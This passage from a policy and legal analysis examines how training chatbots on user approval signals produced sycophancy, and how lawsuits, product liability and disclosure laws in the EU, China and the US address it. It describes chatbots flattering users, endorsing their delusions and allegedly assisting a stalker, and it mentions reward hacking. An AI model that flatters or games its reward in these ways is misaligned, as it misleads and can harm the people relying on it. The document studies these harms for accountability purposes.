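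The mother of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide, makes similar allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), including that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o sycophantic to keep users engaged. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026. It says one concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, and the other two concern adults who say they became psychotic.

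These complaints often claim more than they need to. Lines's lawyers write that OpenAI "engineered" GPT-4o to flatter, whereas OpenAI says the flattery was an accident of training. Strict liability applies even if a defect was accidental. Proof of intent would help the plaintiffs win punitive damages, but by focusing on intent they invite the company to answer a charge that may well be false.

Other suits involve harm to third parties:

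- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court and his in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the second case in favour of the first (Daily Journal (2026)), so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.
- A woman who says her former partner stalked her with ChatGPT's help alleges, in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". A judge ordered the company to keep his account locked for several weeks (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). That was an emergency measure about one user, not a finding about the model.
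- OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A suit from late October 2026 may be easier to prove than any of these. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If that is true, whether the advice caused her death is a familiar kind of medical question. But the defect might be inaccurate medical information rather than a tendency to please users, in which case user ratings would have little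 to do with it.

### From one conversation to one reward signal

An injured user does not always have to explain where a chatbot's sycophancy came from. Under the consumer expectations test, the user only has to show that the chatbot was unacceptably sycophantic and that this caused the injury. The reward signal matters if the user argues that giving less weight to user ratings would have been a safer design, or that the company was negligent in using them. The court then has to ask what the chatbot would have said if the company had trained it differently.

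Such a claim can fail on dates alone. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update it had trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, and Lines's attempt was in March. Lines's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about the later update. His lawyers will need evidence about the versions he used, which OpenAI may have trained on other signals, such as users' choices between two replies.

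Even with the right version, chance plays a part, because the same model can answer the same message in different ways. Suppose a model endorses a certain delusion p₀ of the time without the reward signal and p₁ of the time with it. If the signal only ever adds endorsements, the probability that it was responsible for a given one is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If training raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 40%, the probability that training caused a given instance is 50%. A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so this plaintiff narrowly fails. If training raises the rate from 20% to 65%, the probability is 69% and the plaintiff succeeds on causation. The training signal must therefore more than double the rate, a threshold some American courts have also applied to evidence about drugs and chemicals.

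This arithmetic is too strict for long conversations. A user who voices a delusion 100 times would receive about 40 endorsements instead of 20. Nobody could say which 20 were extra, but the user's lawyers could argue that the extra encouragement was a substantial factor in the illness. They would still need medical evidence that the amount of encouragement mattered.

Outsiders can't estimate p₀ or p₁ for the model a plaintiff used. The company might be able to, if it has kept the right records:

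- logs of which model version, system prompt and stored memories lay behind each reply
- the reward models and their weights, with which an expert could score the reply the user received against a more candid one
- copies of the model from before and after training on the signal, and any trial versions with other weights
- A/B test results and testers' comments, which bear on what managers knew
- safety scores and usage records for the user, like those the Raine family cites.

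The copies of the model would be the most valuable evidence. An expert could give each version the user's real messages many times and count how often it endorsed the delusion. The comparison works for only one reply at a time, because a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next. It may also understate the effect, because even a candid model may keep flattering the user if the earlier replies did. Still, it would measure an effect that could otherwise only be guessed at. Meta's three versions show that a developer can produce this evidence before release if it chooses to, which would be far cheaper than training a new version of a large model years later for one lawsuit.

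### The European Union's new directive

European law will soon make some of this easier for claimants. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Like its predecessor, it imposes liability without fault. It settles whether software counts as a product by including it in the definition. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet.

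The preamble also says that information is not a product, so the problem that troubled Conway remains. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column gave harmful advice. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The claimant's best reply is that the complaint is about software that adapts to each user's delusions, which a newspaper column doesn't do.

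Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider circumstances including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias reached the opposite conclusion about the manufacturer of the learning lifts.

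The directive also changes the time at which courts judge a product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the product was still under its control and the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers stays under the developer's control. If OpenAI again restored an older version that it knew was sycophantic, a court could judge that version by what users were entitled to expect at the time of the injury. However, the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better version exists.

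Developers have another defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict it. The standard is the general state of knowledge, not what the company knew. The defence looks hopeless for sycophancy, on which researchers have published for years. A developer surprised by something like Meta's goodbyes would have a better case.

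Compensation covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A psychotic episode that needs treatment would qualify. Compensation would not cover the slight reluctance to apologise that Cheng and colleagues measured, or savings lost on a business plan that a chatbot had praised.

The rules on evidence may matter most for emergent traits. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This is a bigger change than it would be in the United States, because many European courts give claimants little access to an opponent's files. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them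 excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to establish. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but would probably need records of how it trained the system.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. The country's courts must apply its existing law, reading it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

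The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, a link that is hard to prove when the fault lies in a training objective. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product directive, such as the investor in the praised business plan, must therefore rely on ordinary national law.

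### Bills in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would likewise classify AI systems as products. It would also create a federal right to sue when a defective system causes harm. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, so OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT did not cause a death.

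## What disclosure laws require companies to say about objectives

People who sue over an emergent trait may not learn what the company trained its system to increase until the case is well under way. Disclosure laws can reveal this earlier because they apply whether or not anyone has been hurt. How useful they are depends on who receives the information, whether the company must state the objective, whether it must name the user signals and their weights, and whether an update triggers a new disclosure. The main laws in the European Union, China and the United States each fall short on at least one of these points, and the most detailed disclosures usually go to regulators in confidence.

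### Social feeds in the European Union

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Under the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the explanation must include the most significant criteria for suggesting information and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

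Parameters here are inputs such as watch history or location. A platform that gives watch history more weight than location must therefore explain why, but not how much more. The article does not expressly require it to say what the ranking is meant to increase. The platform also does not have to list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10*. If engineers double the weight on replies, the platform can leave its terms unchanged as long as the general description is still true.

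TikTok's help page on how it recommends content is typical. It lists user interactions and information about the content and the user, and says that interactions, which may include time spent watching, generally carry the most weight in the For You feed. Ben Smith reported in the New York Times in 2021 that a leaked internal document named retention and time spent as the measures to optimise, and contained a formula adding up predicted likes, comments and playing time, each multiplied by a value. Someone who reads the help page learns that TikTok takes account of how long people watch, but not that it is trying to make them watch for longer.

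Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, and to take reasonable measures against those risks (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). Those risks include serious harm to users' physical and mental health, so an honest assessment of a feed should discuss what the feed is built to maximise. The platform gives the full assessment to regulators and later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential material.

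Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) requires platforms to repeat their risk assessment every year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. A new button clearly counts as a functionality, but a new weight in a ranking formula may not, even though it can change what people see far more. Companies can also complete the assessment without seriously addressing the objective. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations could harm users.

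Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand an explanation of how a very large platform designed and tested its recommender system, and lets approved researchers request data for studying systemic risks. *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* notes that many people regard these research rights as pivotal. The Commission's detailed rules mention A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request, so a researcher could in principle obtain the results of a trial that compared two sets of weights. If the platform objects that the data would expose trade secrets, a regulator decides.

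These rights have little effect if nobody enforces them. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the Act's transparency rules depends critically on the bodies that oversee them. Bovens's warning against relying on transparency alone also applies here.

### China's algorithm registry

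China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and on paper they require more public explanation of purpose than Article 27 does. Companies must publish the basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms of their algorithms. The rules also cover algorithms that generate content, so they can apply to chatbots.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Within ten working days of launch, they must file information that includes the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. They must report any changes to this information within ten working days.

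China's internet regulator published short descriptions of 30 algorithms in August 2022. According to the BBC, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, was listed as judging users' interests from what they click, comment on, like or dislike. The entry gave no weights for these signals, so the Chinese public learned about as much as Europeans can learn from TikTok's help page. The regulator, which also censors the internet, receives more information. Knowing how a feed works helps a government both protect users from it and control what they see.

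### What the EU's AI Act asks developers to write down

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about objectives. Its *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The documentation must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The people responsible for tests must date and sign the test reports, which would make it harder for them to say later that someone else ran them.

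However, most chatbots and social feeds do not count as high-risk, and the requirements are not yet in force even for systems that do. Amendments of 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). A recruitment system already on sale by December 2027 will generally be exempt until its provider substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

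Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Meta AI, must document a separate list of items, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The list includes the model's optimisation target and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the amendments did not delay it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and, since the amendments, the chatbots they build on their own models. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines.

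The word "parameters" in Annex XI is ambiguous. It could mean the weights on different rewards, which is what an outsider would most want to know. But AI developers normally use the word for the billions of numbers inside a model, and Annex XI uses it that way when it requires the "number of parameters". A developer could therefore leave out how much users' approval counts and still argue that it has described its objective.

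A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a standard way to comply. OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. The code's *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and 200 on the reasons for key choices. In the form's sample answer, the developer trains the model on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful. That phrase could describe either rankings by paid annotators with written guidelines or hearts from anonymous users, so a developer who wrote at this level of detail could switch from one to the other without changing the description.

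The form also has a box to tick if the training data includes "User data". Ticking it would not show whether the developer used people's conversations as examples of language or used their ratings as a reward.

Only the AI Office and national authorities can see a developer's answer about the objective, and they must request it, give a legal basis, ask only for what is strictly necessary and keep the answer confidential. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers need only consider whether to make any of it public. They must update the documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a trait appeared after an update, the AI Office could compare the documentation from before and after, provided that both sets were detailed enough to show a difference.

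Developers of the most powerful models also commit under the code to describe how they intend the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists what this description covers, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt. For GPT-4o, the description would have included OpenAI's guidance against flattery but not the reward signal that worked against that guidance.

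### American laws on data, disasters and companions

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary includes the data's sources and size, whether it contains personal information, and how it serves the system's purpose. Developers must publish the summary again before they release a substantially modified version, which can include a fine-tuned one. This requirement is more useful to the public than any of the AI Act's rules on updates, but it doesn't cover the system's objective.

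SB 53, which took effect in California on the same day, requires developers of the largest models to publish reports on new and substantially modified models. The biggest companies must also publish a safety framework. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If a flattering chatbot made thousands of people ill, one at a time, the harm would fall outside that definition. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly focuses on severe harm.

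States are now legislating on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human, and to publish their procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. Neither disclosure covers what the chatbot was trained to increase. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues for transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls rather than age checks and bans.

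The most searching questions so far have come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In September 2025 the FTC opened a study of seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, that offer chatbots people may use as companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to provide sworn answers and documents on subjects including:

- features and practices that made chats longer or more frequent, or were likely to
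- how the company trained, fine-tuned and tested its models
- research, including A/B tests, on engagement or harm
- measures against harm that it considered, and why it rejected any of them
- concerns that employees raised about harmful effects
- the job title of whoever approved each version for release.

The order does not explicitly require companies to disclose reward signals or their weights, so a company might describe its training only in general terms. But the order defines "describe in detail" strictly, requiring the company to explain each material change since January 2022 and give its date and the reasons for it. Few other government questions to AI companies would show so precisely who made which decisions.

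The public may never see most of the answers, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, still described the report as forthcoming in June 2026 (MLex, 2026), and such studies often take years (DLA Piper, 2025). The agency has since begun a separate investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

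| Rule | Who is told | Is the objective stated? | Are user signals and weights named? | Does an update trigger disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users | Not expressly | Main criteria, without numbers | Only if the published description is no longer accurate |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34–35 | Regulators; the public sees an edited version | Only as far as it bears on risk | Only as far as they bear on risk | Every year, and before critical new functions |
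| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | If they ask | If they ask | No |
| China's 2022 rules | The public in outline; the regulator in more detail | General purpose | Some signals; no weights in the published list | Changes to registered details, within ten working days |
| AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | Authorities | Yes | Arguably | The company updates its file |
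| AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | Arguably | The company updates its file |
| AB 2013 | The public | No | Sources of data, without weights | Yes, if substantial |
| SB 53 | The public and the state | No | No | Yes, for new or substantially modified frontier models |
| FTC orders | The FTC | Indirectly | Indirectly | Past changes only |

### What the public would have learned about hearts and thumbs-ups

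Article 27 would probably not apply if Meta gave heart reactions a weight of 0.1 in a chatbot it offered today, because a chatbot that writes a reply is not choosing or ordering items for a feed. It would apply to Facebook's old practice of counting an emoji reaction as five likes. Users would have had a right to know that reactions mattered and why, but not to know the five-to-one ratio.

Meta's risk assessments could still cover the chatbot. The preamble to the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, calls the assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining AI built into a very large platform. Meta AI is available inside Facebook and Instagram, so the Commission could ask how the heart reward affected users. Under the AI Act, the AI Office could request the model's documentation, but an answer as general as the sample in the form would not mention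 hearts.

The public might learn more from AB 2013 than from either European law. Meta would have to summarise its training data, including, on a natural reading, the million conversations it had labelled by whether the user left a heart. Meta could argue that it used these conversations to train the reward model, not the chatbot itself. Even if that argument failed, the summary would not include the weight of 0.1. The public knows about the weights Meta tested only because Han and colleagues chose to publish them.

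OpenAI's thumbs-up signal is a harder test for disclosure laws because the company added it to a model that was already in use. In April 2025 neither the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models nor the two California laws applied. If they had, OpenAI would have had to update its AI Act documentation, but the AI Office would have had no particular reason to ask for it that week. The model update lasted less than a week, which is hardly enough time for a regulator to make a formal request and study the answer.

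A public notice about data could have worked faster. If the update counted as a substantial modification, AB 2013 would have required the developer to publish a new summary of its training data before release, and users' ratings might have appeared in it for the first time. Most people would have ignored that line, but a researcher who had read Williams and colleagues' experiments might have tested the new model for flattery on the day it was released.

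The Digital Services Act would have helped only if ChatGPT's search function qualified it as a very large online search engine. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that a new reward signal is not a new functionality.

The FTC may know more about the April update than any other outsider. Its order covers material changes since 2022, so OpenAI's answers should describe the thumbs-up signal, the reasons for adding it, and any concerns staff raised about harm. The answers could settle how clearly testers warned of sycophancy, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe differently from OpenAI. But the answers were due about six months after the rollback, and only FTC staff can read them in full.

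### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Article 27 requires platforms to put the explanation in their terms and conditions, where few people will read it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. People are unlikely to read an explanation of ranking parameters more carefully.

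Disclosure can still work if companies respond to it when their customers don't. A food company, for example, may change a recipe to avoid printing an embarrassing number on the packet. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of food labelling and found that labels cut consumers' fat intake by about 10%, while manufacturers reduced the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%.

Reward weights, however, have no common unit, whereas trans fat is measured in grams that anyone can compare between packets. A weight of 0.1 on hearts could be strong at one company and weak at another, depending on how each scales its scores and which prompts it trains on. Some readers have already misread X's published weights. A rule that required only the weights would produce numbers that few people could interpret. Results such as Meta's, which show how the chatbot's behaviour changed at each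 weight, would be easier to understand and harder to dismiss.

Disclosure has sometimes failed in other fields. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades. Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data, found no such effect, and attributed the apparent fall largely to a salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A developer that has disclosed that it rewards engagement might likewise feel freer to reward it more. None of these studies concerns AI training, so we can only guess whether developers would react like food companies or like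 those advisers.

Companies object that publishing objectives would give away trade secrets. The risk of copying is not a very persuasive objection to publishing only the weights, because X and Meta's own researchers have published theirs, and a rival would still lack the data and the users. The risk of manipulation is a better reason for secrecy, since a spammer who knows how heavily X rewards copied links will ask people to copy them. Confidential disclosure to a regulator avoids that problem, but the public then has to trust the regulator to ask good questions and act on the answers.

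In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts give states more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in commercial settings than opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets.

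A law requiring companies to list their user signals, the weights and the results of tests might be safer in court than one requiring them to assess the dangers. A statement that hearts had a weight of 0.1 looks much more like a fact than an opinion, while a required assessment of whether that weight harms teenagers would be easier to challenge. Social networks would have an extra argument against having to list the weights, since *Moody* treats some feeds as editorial expression, and a judge might be reluctant to make an editor publish a formula for choosing stories.

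## Proposals to document training objectives

Where disclosure laws omit training objectives or keep them confidential, the public depends on what developers choose to publish. Many publish model cards, which describe a model's uses and test results, and some publish behaviour specifications, which set out how a model should act. A developer can write both without mentioning which user signals it trained the model on or how much weight they had. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep a record of the objective itself and to update that record whenever the objective changes.

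### What developers publish now

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that a new card for every version would still not make a developer accountable. A card doesn't record why the developer chose a learning method, what it expected from that method or what evidence would change its mind. A company can also replace a model without visibly changing the product. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, all under the same name.

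Behaviour specifications bear more directly on flattery because developers use them to state what they want. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the situations they did not anticipate. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond after learning more or thinking for longer, which is similar to the distinction Kleinberg and colleagues draw between impulses and considered views.

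According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec's commitment on engagement is to users' benefit, not to revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of this commitment depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial, and how.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* governs the model's conduct more than the company's. An earlier version (2025) has a "No other objectives" rule, which forbids models from pursuing their own survival or revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money wonders about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should compare the plans without pushing the paid one. A model could obey this rule in every conversation and still be ingratiating because it was trained with a reward for thumbs-ups. The rule doesn't restrict which rewards the company chooses. OpenAI also acknowledged that the public version might omit details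 and that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but neither approach obliges a company to list its reward signals. These documents still help with accountability. OpenAI had discouraged sycophancy in writing, so it could hardly claim that a sycophantic GPT-4o was behaving as intended.

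The yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how open developers are in general. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. Part of the fall may come from stricter marking, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes stricter standards for several indicators. Part may also come from a different set of companies, as xAI and Midjourney, which came last, were new to the index.

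An overall score is also a poor guide to how much a company discloses about its rewards, since the company could disclose nothing about them and still do well on the other indicators. OpenAI's score is of little use for judging GPT-4o, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) evaluated o3.

### What goes into a Reward Report

Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report for systems that change after release, whether or not their developers call the process reinforcement learning. It has six sections:

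1. System details: who runs the system, who wrote the report, whom to contact and the dates on which the reward is in use.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal in ordinary words, the reasons for using a learning system at all, the measures that make up the reward, and any known cases of reward hacking in the field.
3. Institutional interface: whose interests the system affects, what part those people will play in later reports, and how a user can contest a decision.
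4. Implementation: how the developer built the reward, scaled its terms against one another, collected the data, and filtered or reweighted it.
5. Evaluation: the tests before release, how far they predict behaviour with real users, and any surprises since.
6. System maintenance: how often the developer will revise the report, which events would prompt an earlier revision, and a log of changes.

Several entries are relevant to emergent traits. In the second section, developers must list the measures they use to tune the system, even those that are not part of the reward. A company that kept thumbs-ups out of training but chose which versions to release based on how often users returned would have to list return visits. Developers also name "oversight metrics", which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. For a chatbot, one such metric could be how often it endorses a user's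 false belief.

The main difference from a model card is the change log, in which developers write down what they expect a change to do and later compare this with what happened. The log would help settle disputes over foreseeability, which otherwise rest on emails and memories. A developer that had predicted more flattery could not call it a surprise, and one that had looked carefully and predicted something else would have dated evidence that it took care.

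### The worked examples

Gilbert and colleagues wrote four sample reports, on a game-playing system called MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens, a traffic controller and a Meta chatbot.

The traffic report describes an imaginary deployment near a freeway exit in California, where a controller advises self-driving cars in order to prevent stop-and-go jams. It gives the whole reward as a formula:

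r(t) = ‖v_des‖ − ‖v_des − v(t)‖ − α·Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0)

The desired speed v_des is 25 metres per second and v(t) is the actual speed of the traffic. Each h_i is the gap in seconds between a controlled car and the one ahead, h_max is one second, and α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows at half a second, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. A reader can see that following this closely lowers the reward only as much as a drop in speed of 0.05 metres per second would.

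The controller may still take safety into account, because a collision ends the simulated run and loses it all the reward it would have earned afterwards. A reader needs to know both the weights and the rules of the simulation to judge how carefully the controller will drive.

In the imaginary log, the deployed system earns less reward than the simulation predicted, which triggers a review. The engineers find that their 500-metre simulated road was too short for realistic jams to form, and extend it to 800 metres. A shortfall in reward exposes this failure, but it would not expose flattery, which raises the reward.

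BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022, is a harder and more relevant case. Meta intended the chatbot to improve through feedback, and users could rate each message thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Gilbert and colleagues, who compiled the report from public documents and correspondence with Meta's team, doubted that the ratings were a sound basis for evaluation. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic, so perhaps only the best and worst replies drew a reaction. The bot might therefore have been much less helpful than the ratings suggested.

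The report also has large gaps. Its entries on how Meta measured the reward and on engineering tricks are blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model, and the researchers could not tell how it would weigh users' ratings against paid annotators' labels. One entry describes the reward as minimising safety risk, while another lists thumbs-up votes among the performance measures, and the report does not explain how the two are related. If sympathetic experts in touch with the developers could not fill in these entries, a template alone will not get this information disclosed.

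The report's list of expected failures is more worrying because it omits flattery, although the chatbot was due to learn from users' approval. The list includes offensive language, bias, false information and excessive caution. The report dates from January 2023, when researchers had only recently begun to measure sycophancy in language models, and the quality of such a list depends on what its writers know.

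Gilbert and colleagues invited others to contribute reports on popular systems through a public repository. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion white paper, sets certification as the long-term goal, with agencies such as the FTC among the readers. The EU's AI Act will require something similar, but only for high-risk systems.

### Newer proposals

In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that platforms publish the data and weights behind their recommender systems and the measures they use to assess long-term value to users and to judge their product teams. Disclosing how companies judge their teams would fill a gap in most accounts of training, which leave out targets such as OpenAI's target for daily active users.

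*Better Feeds* also recommends long-term experiments in which a randomly chosen group keeps an older version of the feed while everyone else receives the changes. After many months, the platform compares the groups and publishes the overall results. Such a trial could detect harm that builds up too slowly to show up in a seven-day A/B test, if the platform measures something besides how much people use the feed.

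Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, focuses on what happens after models are released. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 developers and finds uneven progress in documenting their models' effects. The practices it tracks include sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Investigators could use such information to discover that a trait is hurting people, but they would still need a record of the training objective to trace the trait's origin.

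### A record of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's post-mortem on its April 2025 update is one of the fuller accounts a developer has given of a training mistake. The record below is a shortened Reward Report based only on that account.

| Entry | What OpenAI disclosed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System and dates | GPT-4o in ChatGPT; released 24–25 April 2025, withdrawn from 28 April | Known |
| Purpose of the update | Better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data | Partly known |
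| Reward signals | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, added to signals for correctness, safety and other qualities; the "primary" signal is not identified | Partly known |
| Weights | Nothing | Undisclosed |
| Source of the ratings | ChatGPT users; no numbers, dates or filtering | Partly known |
| Measures used to choose the release | Test scores, ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns; no figures | Partly known |
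| Check for sycophancy | None among the release tests | Known |
| Expected failures | Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o; no forecast for this update | Partly known |
| People consulted | Expert testers and a small number of users | Partly known |
| Who approved the release | "We" | Undisclosed |
| Results that would stop the release | Failing a safety test; no threshold for personality or behaviour | Partly known |
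| Change log | Separate tests of each change, then a combined model; explanation written afterwards | Partly known |

Only two of the 12 entries are complete. They give the dates and show that a test was missing, so an outsider can reconstruct much of what happened but cannot tell what the objective was. These details became public only after the rollback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little about them.

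Publishing the weights would probably not have stopped the launch. OpenAI's engineers presumably knew them already, and a number such as 0.2 would have meant little to a manager without evidence of its effect on the model. The entries on sycophancy would have been more likely to stop it. Staff had discussed the risk, so an honest author would have listed sycophancy as an expected failure and written "none" beside the check for it. A manager who saw both entries alongside a new reward for users' approval would have had an obvious reason to ask for a test.

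A rule for delaying the release might also have helped. OpenAI decided how much its expert testers' doubts mattered only after the A/B results had come in, when a popular model was ready to launch. It could have written beforehand that any doubt about the model's manner would delay the launch until someone had tested for a specific fault. Managers could still have overruled the testers, but they would have had to break their own rule and record why.

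These proposals would not have guaranteed a better decision. A record can make managers confront a known risk, but they may still accept it, as OpenAI did when it restored the late-March version.

### When the record is wrong or uninformative

A developer can honestly describe the objective it intended and still be wrong about the one it used. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

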